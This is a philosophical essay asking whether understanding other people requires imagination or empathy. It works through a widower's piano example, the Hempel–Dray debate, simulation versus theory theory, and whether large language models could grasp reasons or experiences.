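# Whether understanding people requires imagination and empathy, and whether machines could have either

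## What understanding, imagination and empathy mean

Philosophers have argued for about three centuries over what it takes to understand another person. One tradition, from Giambattista Vico in Italy through Wilhelm Dilthey in Germany to R. G. Collingwood in England, holds that some understanding of people comes only from reconstructing their point of view in imagination. Some philosophers add that one must respond to that point of view with feeling. Functionalists, who identify mental states by what they do, reply that a system understands people if it can do what understanding enables, by whatever means. The argument now extends to machines, because some computer programs converse fluently about grief, love and money, and people disagree about whether they understand anyone.

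An invented example helps to distinguish understanding, imagination and empathy. A widower owns a piano that was his wife's. Nobody plays it. A dealer offers him a good price, and he refuses.

The dealer expected this. He has visited many bereaved households and noticed that people seldom sell a dead spouse's instrument in the first years. This is a decent rule, and from it he knows that the widower will refuse. But if the rule is all he has, it won't help him when the case changes. He cannot say why a higher offer makes the widower angrier, or whether the widower would give the piano to one of his wife's pupils.

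A neighbour imagines herself in the widower's position, looking at the closed lid and the stool while a stranger names a sum. She may then notice that, for him, accepting the money would mean agreeing that the piano is furniture. That would explain his anger, and it suggests that he might give the piano to someone who would play it. She may also be wrong, perhaps because she has imagined her own grief instead of his.

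A friend of the widower feels some of the loss himself and finds the refusal fitting, whereas the dealer only expected it. Philosophers disagree about whether this response adds to the friend's understanding or only changes how he treats the widower.

The dealer, the neighbour and the friend each have some grasp of a concern, which is something that matters to a person, together with why and how much it matters. With enough cases and detail, the dealer might come to answer every question that the neighbour can, without imagining anything. Most of the philosophical dispute is about this improved dealer.

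### Understanding, knowledge and eclipses

Knowledge can come in single facts. A person can know that it is raining while knowing almost nothing about what rain is or when it will stop, to take an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021). Understanding is a grasp of how things are connected, which lets one explain, predict and handle new cases. Stephen Grimm's *Understanding as an Intellectual Virtue* (2017) describes an eight-year-old who sees a helium balloon rise for the first time. She considers whether the colour, the time of day or the person who let go made the difference, and concludes that it was the gas. She can now say some of what would have happened if things had been different, for example that a red balloon would also have risen and an empty one would not. If she later learns that helium is lighter than air, her understanding grows to cover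 more possibilities, because she can work out that hydrogen would also make a balloon rise.

Being told the cause of something may not be enough to understand why it happened. The philosopher Bradford Skow gives the example of someone who knows that litmus paper turned red because it was dipped in acid, but still does not understand why, since he has no idea how acid does that. Other philosophers find this too strict. People surely understand why their eyes water when they chop onions, though few could describe the chemistry. It seems sensible to treat understanding as a matter of degree. If the dealer tells an assistant "it was his wife's", the assistant knows the cause of the refusal and understands it a little. How much he understands depends on what else he can do with that information.

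Philosophers also dispute whether understanding is a kind of knowledge. Grimm (2014), in *Understanding as knowledge of causes*, sets the traditional view against its recent critics. On that view, a person who moves from knowing that an eclipse occurred to understanding why has simply learned its cause. Duncan Pritchard and Alison Hills disagree, because they think understanding is compatible with a kind of luck that rules out knowledge. Suppose faulty wiring burned down a house, and every source but one gives a plausible false story. They argue that someone who happens to consult the one good source understands why the house burned but does not know why, since he could so easily have asked another. This dispute does not affect the piano example.

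Feeling that you understand something is also different from understanding it. Conspiracy theories give people a strong sense that everything fits. The psychologist Frank Keil found that people often believe they understand how a helicopter gets its lift, or how pedals drive a bicycle, when they are badly mistaken. So the neighbour's feeling that she now understands why the widower refused is not evidence that she does.

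According to *Varieties of understanding*, we can understand an eclipse just by identifying the natural laws behind it or its place in a network of causes. People, unlike eclipses, have a point of view on their situation, and the tradition of Vico, Dilthey and Collingwood, usually called the humanistic tradition, starts from that difference. Its defenders imagine a psychologist who has correctly mapped all of Abraham Lincoln's beliefs, hopes and fears, and every dependence between them. They say the psychologist would still lack an important sort of understanding, namely how the world looked to Lincoln.

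Grimm makes the same point with a traveller from a remote part of the universe, who studies a human being and learns how the parts of his mind depend on one another. The human might still complain that the traveller does not really understand him, and Grimm thinks he could mean two things. He could mean that the traveller does not know how crimson looks or how garlic smells. Or, more importantly in Grimm's view, he could mean that the traveller cannot take up his attitudes, that is, imagine caring about things as he does. In the piano example, someone with this second limitation would know that the widower values the instrument but be puzzled that anyone could. Elsewhere Grimm goes further and holds that understanding people involves a kind of "taking to be good" as well as a grasp of structure. Felipe Morales criticises this claim in *On understanding people, structure, desires, and ourselves*.

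The humanistic tradition has always had opponents. Positivist philosophers of the mid-twentieth century objected that people too easily project their own cares onto others, and that reliving an experience does not explain it, since someone can live through an event without knowing why it happened. Critical theorists, who study how social power shapes thought, objected that a person's own view may hide the real source of their behaviour. For example, the widower may believe that he is honouring his wife when he is in fact ashamed of having mocked her playing, and a neighbour who fully shared his perspective would make the same mistake.

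### Supposing, picturing and imagining an experience

"Imagine" covers several activities. Roughly, in all of them a person represents something without taking it to be how things actually are for them at that moment. Even this common feature is hard to define. The philosopher Kendall Walton surveyed many examples in his influential book on make-believe and wrote that he could not say what they share. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imagination* (2011, revised January 2026) draws some distinctions that are important here.

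To suppose something is to accept it for the sake of argument and see what follows. The dealer can suppose that he doubles his offer and reason that the widower, who has a pension and no debts, will refuse again. He can do this without picturing the widower or having any sense of how the offer would strike him.

Picturing uses mental imagery, which is something like perception without the object. The dealer may picture the piano clearly while working out whether it will go through the door. Imagining a suitcase alone in a room and imagining one with a cat hidden behind it can involve the same mental image, so something besides the image must determine which one the person is imagining. Some people report that they form no mental images, a condition called aphantasia. Researchers have not settled whether these people lack imagery or have imagery too weak or too unconscious to report. Either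 way, it would be rash to define imagination as having mental images and then conclude that people with aphantasia cannot imagine a friend's grief.

Experiential imagination is imagining undergoing something. Philosophers often use Napoleon as an example. One can imagine being Napoleon from the outside by picturing a scene in which one is Napoleon, with the hat and the horse. To imagine it from the inside, one must also take his perspective on the scene. Magdalena Balcerak Jackson uses this sort of difference to separate imagination from supposition. On her account, imagining simulates another possible perspective or experience, while supposing only accepts a proposition and reasons from it. Gregory Currie and Ian Ravenscroft instead treat supposition as a kind of imagining. The disagreement is partly about how to use the word "imagination". But anyone who claims that understanding people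 requires imagination should mean more than supposition, because even a chess program can suppose.

Perspective-taking is experiential imagination applied to another person. It means imagining a situation as that person faces it, with their beliefs, aims and feelings. A neighbour who has never cared for music, and who only imagines herself in the widower's place, will conclude that he should take the money. To take his perspective, she must first set aside her own indifference to music. When she then works through his reasons in her own mind to see why he refused, she is doing what the philosopher Karsten Stueber calls re-enactive empathy.

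### Empathy and the responses it gets confused with

The English word "empathy" is little more than a century old. It translates the German *Einfühlung*, "feeling into", which Johann Gottfried Herder had used in the eighteenth century for the slow process of feeling one's way into a foreign culture. Around 1900 the German philosopher Theodor Lipps used *Einfühlung* to explain how we perceive both beauty and other minds. In his theory, an observer who sees an angry face instinctively tends to imitate it and feels a trace of anger as a result. Because the observer is unaware of the imitation, they see the anger in the face. Lipps called this process inner imitation.

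The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy* credits the psychologist Edward Titchener with introducing "empathy" in 1909. *Understanding Others*, a review of Susan Lanzoni's history of the subject, says she dates the first uses, by Titchener and James Ward, to 1908, and mentions a claimed use from 1895. An earlier attempt at translation was "infeeling", according to The Philosophers' Magazine's *empathy and the danger of inventing words*. Lanzoni's *Empathy in Translation* (2012) shows that in Titchener's laboratory "empathy" meant projecting imagined bodily movements, and the feelings that go with them, into an object, rather than understanding other minds. Titchener also used the word inconsistently, and *Introspection and empathy* counts at least three different things he called by that name. The word was still used loosely in 1969, when the psychologist Ezra Stotland defined empathy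 so broadly that envy of a happy person, or pleasure at someone's misfortune, would count.

Most psychologists now separate four responses, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with a funeral. Suppose a colleague who hardly knew the widower's wife attends her funeral, hears people crying and feels his own throat tighten. This is emotional contagion, in which he catches the mood of the people around him, much as a newborn cries on hearing another newborn cry. He may not realise where the feeling came from.

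The friend is also sad, but his attention is on the widower, and he knows that the grief he feels is the widower's. This is empathy, which means sharing or re-creating another person's thoughts or feelings while aware that they are that person's. This awareness separates empathy from contagion. On most accounts, the feeling must also be about the right thing. If the friend is sad because funerals remind him of his own father, his sadness resembles the widower's but is about someone else, so it is not empathy with the widower. Theorists disagree about how closely the feelings must match. The psychologist Martin Hoffman required only a feeling that suits the other person's situation better than one's own, so sadness for a child who plays happily, unaware of a grave diagnosis, counts as empathy.

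A cousin feels sorry for the widower and wonders who will cook for him. She feels sympathy, which is concern for another's welfare. She need not share his feelings, and would be just as concerned if he were too numb to feel much. A man at the back finds the occasion unbearable and wants to leave. He feels personal distress, which is caused by the widower's grief but centred on his own discomfort.

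A mourner can go through all four in ten minutes, so experimenters have trouble telling them apart. They also affect one another. Empathy can lead to sympathy, but it can also overwhelm people, who may then slip into personal distress and stop attending to the sufferer. Nurses and others who see misery daily sometimes stop feeling concern. So evidence that someone shares a person's feelings doesn't show that they care about that person, or vice versa.

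Empathy can also be divided into affective and cognitive kinds. Affective empathy is having a feeling that matches or suits another person's situation because of that situation. The friend at the funeral has it. If he also directly apprehends that the widower's grief makes sense, he has what the philosopher Olivia Bailey calls humane understanding. Cognitive empathy is identifying what another person thinks or feels, by any means. The neighbour has it if her imagining led her to the truth. The dealer has it too, though he may never have considered the widower's point of view.

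The term "cognitive empathy" misleads here. By this definition, someone who reads in a medical file that a woman has depression and infers from a textbook that she is sad has cognitive empathy, but people ordinarily use "empathy" for knowing from the inside how someone feels. If the term covers every correct inference about feelings, then "understanding people requires empathy" is true but nearly empty, because it means only that one must get their feelings right. If a newspaper reports that a person or program has high "cognitive empathy" after a test of naming emotions, readers may also think that some sharing of feeling took place, although the score alone shows only accuracy.

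People could understand others accurately in more than one way, and theorists disagree about how they do it. According to theory theory, people work out what others think and feel by applying a body of mostly unspoken knowledge about how minds work. According to simulation theory, they use their own minds as a model. To predict whether a colleague will choose sushi, for example, they run the colleague's likes and beliefs through their own decision-making and see what choice results. Many current accounts combine the two theories.

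### What "necessary" can mean

"Understanding requires imagination" is ambiguous, which has led to a lot of wasted argument. It may mean that imagination is constitutively necessary, or part of what understanding is, so that nothing without it could count as understanding, just as nothing without three sides counts as a triangle. If so, the improved dealer does not understand the widower however many questions he answers, and neither does any machine that cannot imagine. A single clear case of understanding without imagination would refute this very strong claim.

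Imagination is instrumentally necessary if it is the only workable way to understand people, though not part of the understanding itself, just as a telescope is the only way to see Saturn's rings from a garden. The evidence that it is necessary in this sense has to come from psychology. A finding about what works for humans, who have limited memories and whose own minds resemble the ones they study, would not automatically apply to something built differently.

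Something can also be developmentally necessary, meaning that a person needs it to acquire understanding but not to keep it. Stephen Turner, a philosopher of social science, describes a mother who tells her 13-year-old that she does not know what love is. The mother means that the girl lacks the experience needed to grasp the word properly. Some philosophers think the same of chronic pain. If they are right, the neighbour may have needed a loss of her own before she could understand the widower, but may now understand him without imagining or feeling anything in particular.

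In practice these can be hard to tell apart. Grimm imagines an archer who shoots straight only because his bow damps the tremor in his arms. Over the years he learns to steady his arms himself. The steadying that the bow once provided is now part of his skill, and it continues though he no longer notices it. The same could be true of imagination. A hospice nurse with thirty years' experience who says that she just sees what a family needs may have stopped imagining their position, or may be doing it too fast to notice, and we can't tell which from her own report.

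Many in the humanistic tradition claim only that imagination is necessary for one valuable sort of understanding, the sort that the map of Lincoln's mind doesn't provide. A critic can accept this and still hold that the dealer, with a good enough map, understands the widower in another legitimate sense.

### Functionalism and language models

Functionalism defines mental states by what causes them, how they interact with other states and what behaviour they lead to, not by what they are made of. On a functionalist account of understanding, something understands if its states play the right role in explaining, predicting and handling new cases. Imagination and feeling matter only to the extent that they help fill that role.

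The machines at issue are mostly large language models (LLMs). An LLM is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Engineers first train it on an enormous quantity of text, adjusting the numbers so that it gets better at predicting the next word or piece of a word. They then train it further on examples of good answers and ratings of its own answers, until it acts as an assistant that responds to requests. It writes its replies one piece at a time, and each piece depends on everything before it in the conversation. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude both run on LLMs, and many LLMs now accept images and speech as well as text. Training does not give an LLM the experience of losing a wife or owning a piano, though the training text includes a great deal by people who have had both experiences.

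## Understanding people by re-enacting their reasons

The humanistic tradition took its modern form in a dispute about how historians should work. In the nineteenth century the German historian Johann Gustav Droysen wrote that historical research aims to understand events rather than explain them, and by "explain" he meant derive by inference. Dilthey drew the same contrast when he wrote that "we explain nature, but understand the life of the soul". The approach became known as *Verstehen*, German for "understanding". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Droysen and his contemporaries never thought historians could rely on imagination alone. Historians also had to check whether their sources were reliable and how people used words at the time. Collingwood later claimed that understanding people as rational agents requires re-enacting their thoughts, or thinking them through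 again for oneself.

### Hempel's objection and Dray's reply

The philosopher of science Carl Hempel thought that people who make claims like Collingwood's confuse finding an explanation with showing that it is correct. In his view, we explain an event by giving grounds for expecting it, and those grounds include a general law. People often leave the law out. Someone who says butter melted because it landed in a hot frying pan assumes a law about butter and heat, and can state it if challenged. In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation and Other Essays in the Philosophy of Science*, Hempel compares such explanations to mathematical proofs that skip obvious steps.

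The neighbour might imagine herself in the widower's place and find that she too would refuse the dealer's money. Hempel would say that she has a promising hypothesis, but no evidence yet that bereaved people in general refuse for this reason. He also thought that explanation does not require imagination. A historian who cannot imagine being a paranoid ruler may still explain the ruler's actions using the principles of abnormal psychology. If the neighbour protested that her explanation makes the refusal comprehensible, Hempel would answer that "comprehensible" is a psychological term, not a logical one.

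William Dray, a philosopher of history who followed Collingwood, doubted that historians' explanations depend on laws. In *The Doctrine of Implicit Law*, a chapter of his 1957 book on historical explanation, he considers one of Hempel's examples, the farmers who left the Dust Bowl for California because of drought and sandstorms. If the law is that farmers always leave dry land when they can reach damper land, a historian can reject it and keep the explanation. If the law is that populations tend to move to regions with better living conditions, it is so general that hardly anything could refute it. Dray thought that adding "usually" does not help, because a law about what usually happens does not explain why it happened this time. Hempel disagreed with this last point, since some basic laws of physics are statistical.

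Dray also argued that historians who explain an action are usually looking for the person's reasons. He took an example from the historian G. M. Trevelyan, who asked why Louis XIV withdrew military pressure from Holland in the summer of 1688, which left William of Orange free to invade England. Trevelyan answered that Louis was annoyed with James II for refusing his help, and expected an invasion to cause a long civil war in England while he conquered Europe at leisure. Once we know this calculation, the withdrawal looks sensible, although it turned out to be a terrible mistake. For Dray, the explanation works because it shows that the action was appropriate given how Louis saw things, which a law about what kings generally do would not show.

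Hempel replied that this explains at most why Louis should have withdrawn, not why he did. Louis could have made this calculation and then withdrawn because his troops were ill. To explain the actual withdrawal, Hempel would add that Louis was a rational agent and that rational agents in his position generally do what he did, so the explanation again depends on a law. It is hard to see how Dray can avoid this. People often have good reasons for an action but do it for some other reason, so a defender of re-enactment must show more than that an action makes sense.

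### The argument from relevance

A stronger argument for re-enactment comes from Jane Heal (1994), in *Simulation vs. Theory Theory*, and from Stueber, who developed it in his book *Rediscovering Empathy* (2006). Stueber accepts that explanations of actions rely on generalisations, as Hempel said. He thinks that we need imagination to find out which of a person's thoughts were reasons. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

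1. To explain an action in the everyday way is to see the person's beliefs and desires as reasons for it, and not only as causes of it.
2. A belief or desire is a reason only in relation to the person's other relevant thoughts.
3. No theory that we have tells us which of a person's thoughts are relevant in a given situation.
4. We can tell which thoughts are relevant by re-enacting the person's thinking, and we have no other way to tell.
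5. So explaining an action in the everyday way requires re-enacting the person's thinking.

Premise 3 rests on the frame problem, a name that comes from early AI research. Programmers who wanted a machine to reason about its actions found that they had to write down what each action left unchanged as well as what it changed, for example that moving a chair does not change the color of the walls. Philosophers now use the name for the wider difficulty of saying which facts are relevant to a question.

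The widower has many thousands of beliefs, including that the piano needs tuning, that the roof leaks, that his wife taught the girl next door, and that Paris is in France. Anyone who wants to predict from a theory what he will do about the dealer's offer needs a rule for choosing among these beliefs. Going through them all and discarding the irrelevant ones would take far too long, and it gives no test for irrelevance. A fixed list won't work either, since almost any belief can become relevant. The leak in the roof, for example, matters a great deal if it is directly above the piano. People usually pick out the relevant beliefs in a second or two, and they can't say how.

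### Testing the premises

Premise 1 is true of many everyday explanations, but not all. People also act from panic, habit and illness. Sometimes we know a person's stated motives, as with some school shooters, and still cannot see how these could have been reasons for what they did. We then fall back on a detached explanation, such as that isolated or depressed people occasionally act this way. Levin, in a review of *Rediscovering Empathy*, also questions whether rationality is the right test. She suggests that we can find an irrational person's behaviour intelligible if we can imagine being irrational in the same way. Imagination would then help us understand people even where there are no good reasons to re-enact. So premise 1 is best read as limiting the argument to actions people take for reasons.

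Premise 2 is hard to deny. The widower's belief that the price is generous is a reason to sell if he wants money and does not think selling would betray his wife. We cannot determine by logic alone which of his beliefs he ought to consider. From "the price is generous" he may validly infer "the price is generous or the moon is made of cheese", but he has no reason to do so.

Levin's main objection is to premise 3. Suppose there are even rough principles about what stands out to people with certain interests and values. Then someone who knew these principles and the widower's values could work out what was relevant to him without re-enacting anything. Levin thinks such principles presumably exist, because otherwise re-enactment would not lead to accurate predictions. She concludes that re-enactment is useful but not necessary, which is close to what Hempel said about empathy.

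Heal's partial answer is that theory theorists have to suppose both that there are principles of relevance and that everyone already knows them. Small children would have to learn them "at the mother's knee", although nobody has managed to write them down. This makes theory theory look less plausible as an account of what people actually do. It does not show that such a theory is impossible, which Heal admits she has not tried to prove.

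Rough principles also leave a lot unexplained, as Hempel's example of a slip by Freud shows. Freud had few patients after returning from a holiday. In his September notes, he wrote "October 20th", the date a new patient had said she would arrive. A law that slips of the pen express strong wishes implies that Freud's slip would express his wish somehow, but not that he would write this particular date. Hempel calls this a partial explanation. A theorist with rough principles of relevance might similarly predict that the widower will think of his wife, but not whether he will give the piano to her pupil. Whether re-enactment does better depends on how accurately people imagine another point of view, which is a question for experiments.

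Premise 4 seems to be the weakest. When the neighbour re-enacts the widower's thinking, she relies on her own sense of what is relevant. This lets her use whatever solution to the frame problem her mind already has without working one out, but it will mislead her if his mind works differently. The philosopher Peter Winch gave the example of understanding a medieval knight. Someone who knows nothing about honour, vows and feudal duty would need to learn a good deal about the knight's culture before they could think as he did. And if the knight were alive, they could simply ask him what mattered.

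In a further argument, which does not depend on relevance, Stueber points out that a thought gives me a reason to act only if I recognise it as mine. Linda's belief that President Clinton had an affair, for example, gives me no reason to criticise him unless I believe it too. Stueber infers that to see how Linda's belief could be a reason for her, I must imagine it as my own. Levin replies that people who give reasons seldom mention their beliefs. If someone asked me why I criticised Clinton, I would say "because he had an affair", which is a claim about Clinton rather than about my beliefs. To see why Linda criticised him, it seems enough to know that she believes he had an affair and that this belief plays a part in her reasoning. Levin's reply seems right to me when I compare it with ordinary conversation, and it leaves the argument from relevance as the better case for re-enactment.

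### Simulation theory, theory theory and a borrowed heart

Heal shows that re-enacting a person's thinking may not be clearly different from applying a theory to it, although premise 4 treats the two as distinct. She uses a definition of tacit knowledge that Martin Davies developed from a suggestion by Gareth Evans. On this definition, a person tacitly knows a theory if they have a separate internal element for each of its statements, and these elements interact in a way that matches its logic. Patterns in the person's judgements are the evidence for this. If one internal change alters a whole family of judgements and leaves the rest alone, we can credit the person with a corresponding piece of theory.

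Heal then imagines someone who can disconnect their own heart, feed it pretend inputs and observe what it does. To predict the heart rate of a friend who has climbed three flights of stairs, they run the experiment on their own heart and get an answer of 120 beats per minute. Their answers depend on factors such as the heart's size and the strength of its muscle, in the same pattern that a good theory of hearts would produce. By the definition, they have a tacit theory of hearts just because they have a heart they can test in this way. Similarly, a person who uses their own mind to predict a friend's decision would have a tacit theory of minds. If the dispute is about mechanisms in the head, simulation theory may therefore be a version of theory theory.

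Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols, who defend theory theory, proposed distinguishing theory from simulation by where the information is stored. On their proposal, a person uses a theory only if the information is stored outside the system that does the person's own practical reasoning. Heal objects that someone who experimented on a spare mind would then have a theory, while someone who used their own mind would not, and that little in philosophy seems to depend on this difference. Evidence from mistakes has not settled the matter either. People often predict others' actions wrongly, which could mean that their theory of minds is wrong. But defenders of simulation can reply that people fed the wrong inputs into a sound process.

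Heal prefers to ask how our abilities are related. She holds that the ability to think about other people's thoughts is an extension of the ability to think about what those thoughts are about. For example, anyone who wants to predict what a banker will conclude from a rise in rates needs to know something about rates. The picture behind theory theory instead treats thoughts as a separate subject with a theory of their own, so knowing about bank rates would help no more in dealing with someone's thoughts about them than in looking after a baby. Heal compares thinking about others' thoughts with wondering "What if it rains?", which uses the same ability as judging that it is raining, with something added. She allows that people also know some general truths about minds, such as that beliefs and desires lead to action, but claims that they cannot get from these truths to specific predictions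 without thinking the other person's thoughts through. *Understanding Other Minds from the Inside* (Heal 2000) again gives this imaginative rethinking of others' thoughts a central place.

A theory theorist could reply that a theory of minds can take knowledge of bank rates as an extra premise. The theory might include the principle that people believe the obvious consequences of their other beliefs. But then it would also have to specify which consequences are obvious to whom, which is the frame problem again. In this form, Heal's position seems to meet the objection from the borrowed heart, because it is about which abilities depend on which, not where the brain stores information.

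However, Heal's position requires less imagination than the word "re-enact" suggests. She asks people to entertain another person's thoughts and work out what follows from them. The dealer does this when he reasons, "Suppose I thought that selling the piano would betray my wife. Then a higher price would only make the offer more insulting." This is closer to supposition than to experiential imagination, because he has not imagined the closed lid or the grief. If the argument from relevance succeeds, it shows that the improved dealer must think as the widower thinks, but not that he must imagine what it is like to be the widower.

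### Mirror neurons

In the 1990s and 2000s, many researchers hoped that neuroscience would support simulation theory. They found that performing an action and watching someone else perform it activate some of the same areas of a person's brain, as do feeling an emotion and recognising it in someone else's face. Researchers attribute these overlaps to mirror neurons, cells that respond both to doing and to seeing. Stueber treats them as the mechanism of what he calls basic empathy, which lets us see at once that someone is angry or is reaching for a cup.

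Critics such as Gergely Csibra and Gregory Hickok doubt that mirroring produces understanding, since the brain may have to work out what another person is doing before it can mirror the action. The neuroscientist Jean Decety argues that the response to another person's pain tracks danger and the urge to withdraw, not how the pain feels. It also varies with how close we feel to the sufferer and whether we think the pain is deserved. Levin adds that quick recognition of anger need not involve mirroring, because with practice people can apply a theory just as quickly. An experienced mechanic, for example, hears at once that a bearing is worn.

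Even if the critics are wrong, mirror neurons give little support to the argument from relevance. A neighbour whose brain mirrored the widower's scowl perfectly would still have to work out why he was scowling. Working out what someone believes and wants mostly involves other parts of the brain, including the medial prefrontal cortex.

### Perceiving, telling stories and asking

Simulation theory and theory theory both assume that other people's minds are hidden, so we need some method for working out what is in them. In *Simulation, projection and empathy*, Dan Zahavi rejects this assumption for basic cases. Simulation theorists often use the example of a chess player who predicts her opponent's next move by imagining herself in his position. In Zahavi's continuation of the example, the opponent suddenly sweeps the pieces off the board, his face contorted with anger. It is implausible that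 she has to imagine herself in his position to see that he is angry. Following the early twentieth-century philosopher Max Scheler, Zahavi holds that we perceive some emotions directly in faces and gestures, and that we don't need to share them to do so. Someone attacked in the street can see the attacker's fury while feeling only fear.

This is a good objection to the idea that all understanding of people begins with simulation. It is much weaker against Heal and Stueber, whose argument is about reasons. The chess player can see that her opponent is angry without seeing whether he is angry about the game, her humming or a letter he received that morning. Zahavi accepts that we sometimes look for reasons, especially when somebody behaves in a puzzling way, but he thinks philosophers have treated these cases as more typical than they are.

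Daniel Hutto and Shaun Gallagher argue that more complex understanding comes from fitting what people do into larger stories and cultural patterns. Someone who grew up with stories about wedding rings and family Bibles already knows roughly what the widower is doing. This explains how people can understand one another quickly without much theory or imagination. But a person usually has several stories available. The widower could be a grieving husband, a shrewd seller holding out for more money or a proud man who dislikes dealers. Choosing the right story requires knowing which details matter, so narrative accounts face the frame problem too. Their defenders might answer that a shared culture solves most of it in advance, by teaching everyone to notice the same things.

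In *Empathy without Simulation*, Matthew Ratcliffe draws on descriptions of empathy by psychiatrists and therapists, who often meet patients whose experiences are very unlike their own and so cannot take a shared background for granted. A therapist who cannot reproduce a patient's experience can still stop assuming that the patient sees things as she does, ask questions, suggest an interpretation and revise it when the patient objects. Ratcliffe holds that this openness to difference can be enough for empathy, and that imagining the other person's experience is optional. He also argues that reproducing a single experience would not be enough, because the therapist needs to know how it fits with the patient's hopes, projects and fears.

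Ratcliffe acknowledges that disputes about what empathy "really" is can become merely verbal. His examples are still a problem for premise 4, because the therapist learns what is relevant from the patient's answers. Heal could say that the therapist has to think the patient's thoughts to follow those answers. That is plausible, but it makes re-enactment part of understanding almost anything anyone says. Historians are in a different position, because they cannot ask Louis XIV what he meant.

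### Grimm on seeing another person's aims as good

The views discussed so far concern how we identify a person's reasons. Grimm thinks we could identify all of them and still fail to understand the person in one important way. His opponent starts with the cause of an action, then adds the belief and desire behind it, and then the whole network of the person's other beliefs and desires. At each stage, someone might still be puzzled, like Grimm's traveller, about why anyone would want such a thing. To remove the puzzle, Grimm says, we have to recognise the person's aim as desirable or worth choosing. He calls this understanding-as-taking-to-be-good and argues that it requires a different attitude from grasping a structure. He also thinks it makes people more tolerant and humble, because they see what others find worth having.

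Morales argues that if "desirable" only means that somebody could coherently want the thing, we can see that it is desirable just by grasping the structure of that person's desires. So Grimm must mean that I could want it myself. But Morales argues that I can find out what I am able to want in much the same way as I find out what others are able to want. I can judge that Sven is able to desire chocolate because he has eaten it before, because his sister likes it and they have similar tastes, or because I can imagine him wanting it. I can use the same sorts of evidence about myself. If so, understanding the people in many of Grimm's cases requires only a grasp of how their desires are structured. Morales thinks there may be one further kind of understanding, which we get by actually coming to desire what the other person desires.

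This may not defeat Grimm. Suppose a man has hated opera all his life, but his three brothers all came to love it at sixty. He has good evidence that he is able to love opera, but he may still have no idea what anyone sees in it. That evidence is about him, whereas Grimm is interested in whether he can see something good in opera.

A more serious worry is that Grimm's requirement seems too strong. We can follow the reasons of an eighteenth-century slave-owner who feared ruin and believed the law was on his side, without finding anything good in owning people. Grimm could answer that we do see something good in avoiding ruin. The requirement would then be only that we can recognise some aim behind the action as worth having. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a person who wants a saucer of mud, for no further purpose, supports this weaker version. Even if we knew everything about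 how this desire affects the person's other desires and actions, we would probably still say that we did not understand it.

### Language models and the frame problem

Philosophers have not solved the frame problem, but LLMs often pick out the considerations that matter in a situation. If someone tells a current LLM about the piano and asks why a higher offer makes the widower angrier, the reply will probably mention his wife and the insult of putting a price on her memory, and probably won't mention the roof. Whatever picks out the relevant considerations developed during training, without engineers writing rules of relevance. Tests of how LLMs model minds show how reliably they do this, but even moderate success matters for the argument from relevance. There are at least three ways to interpret this success, and each affects a different part of the argument.

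LLMs may have a tacit theory of what matters to people. In that case, premise 3 needs rewording, because there is a theory that identifies relevant thoughts, although nobody can read it. Heal's own claim would survive, because she suggested only that there may be no theory of thinking that humans could know and that would yield specific predictions. Researchers could test for a tacit theory, as Davies defines it, by altering one part of the network and checking whether a whole family of answers changes, such as every answer that depends on people's attachment to keepsakes, while other answers stay the same. They might find no such parts. Heal raised this possibility about the human brain in 1994, when she asked what would follow if it were "a great connectionist tangle". A tangled network could still give good answers, but it would not contain a tacit theory by Davies's definition.

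Another possibility is that LLMs re-enact people's thinking. Defenders of premise 4 could then keep it, but they would have to accept that some machines do what they regard as essential to understanding people. LLMs fit part of Heal's description well, because the same network answers questions about pianos and about what people think about pianos, and its designers did not give it a separate component for minds. But Heal also argues that nobody could think about mere possibilities without some beliefs about what is actually true. People disagree about whether an LLM has beliefs of its own or only produces text like that of people who do. If it has none, it has no thinking of its own to extend to anyone else. Re-enactment also works best between similar minds, just as the borrowed heart is useful only if other people's hearts are like it. Any similarity between an LLM's processing and the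 widower's thinking must come mainly from the human writing used in training.

The remaining possibility is that LLMs sort relevant considerations from irrelevant ones without grasping them as reasons. An LLM would then resemble the dealer who has a rule about bereaved households, but it would have an enormous number of rules. It might mention the widower's wife because stories about old pianos and refused offers usually go on to mention a death. Stueber could keep his whole argument, since premise 1 is about seeing thoughts as reasons.

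We can test this interpretation by adding that the wife hated the piano and kept it only to please her mother-in-law. If the LLM is matching familiar stories, it may keep talking about her memory. If it follows how reasons depend on one another, it should say that the refusal now needs a different explanation, and perhaps suggest that the piano reminds the widower of his mother. It should also be able to distinguish a thought that would justify his refusal from the thought that led to it, a distinction Hempel used against Dray.

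If an LLM handled many unfamiliar cases of this sort, anyone who still denied that it grasped reasons would have to say what it lacked. Stueber can't just answer that it lacks re-enactment, because the need for re-enactment is what his argument is meant to establish. Grimm's account suggests another answer, that the LLM might follow all the widower's reasons and still be unable to see anything good in keeping a piano that nobody plays.

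## Whether one must know what an experience is like

Thinking through a person's reasons may not be enough to understand them when part of what matters to them is an experience. Suppose the widower's wife used to play after supper, and he now dreads the silence in the evenings. The dealer can learn that the dread is worst at about eight o'clock and that the widower leaves the radio on to keep it away, but he may still not know what it is like to sit in that room. Not knowing this would hardly matter for understanding some of the widower's other concerns. He wants the girl next door to get the lessons his wife promised her, and he would want this even if he never heard her play.

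Several philosophers have argued that nobody can get this kind of knowledge second-hand. Applied to concerns, the argument runs:

1. Some concerns consist partly in what an experience is like for the person who has it.
2. Only someone who has had an experience, or can imagine it, knows what it is like.
3. Someone who does not know what the experience is like is missing part of what the concern consists in.
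4. So that person does not fully understand the concern.

The conclusion is compatible with the dealer understanding a good deal about the dread, and it does not apply to the promised lessons.

### Parenthood, Mary and the bat

L. A. Paul's work on becoming a parent supports premise 1. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), Paul points out that people deciding whether to have a child usually ask what it would be like, because part of what they hope for or fear is the experience itself. She argues that they cannot know this in advance, because having a child teaches them something they could not have learned otherwise, and it may also change what they care about most. Her argument does not affect other reasons for having children, such as duty to family. But if the experience matters so much to the decision, a childless friend who wants to understand a new parent's concerns has to take it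 into account too.

Frank Jackson's story of Mary supports premise 2. Mary is a brilliant scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. She learns every physical fact about colour vision, then leaves the room and sees something red. Jackson thought it obvious that she now learns what it is like to see red. In 1982 he concluded that not all facts are physical, though he later changed his mind. Premise 2 needs only the weaker claim that Mary could not get this knowledge from her books. *Temperature, Color and the Brain* quotes Jackson as saying that the same style of argument would work for taste, hearing and bodily sensations.

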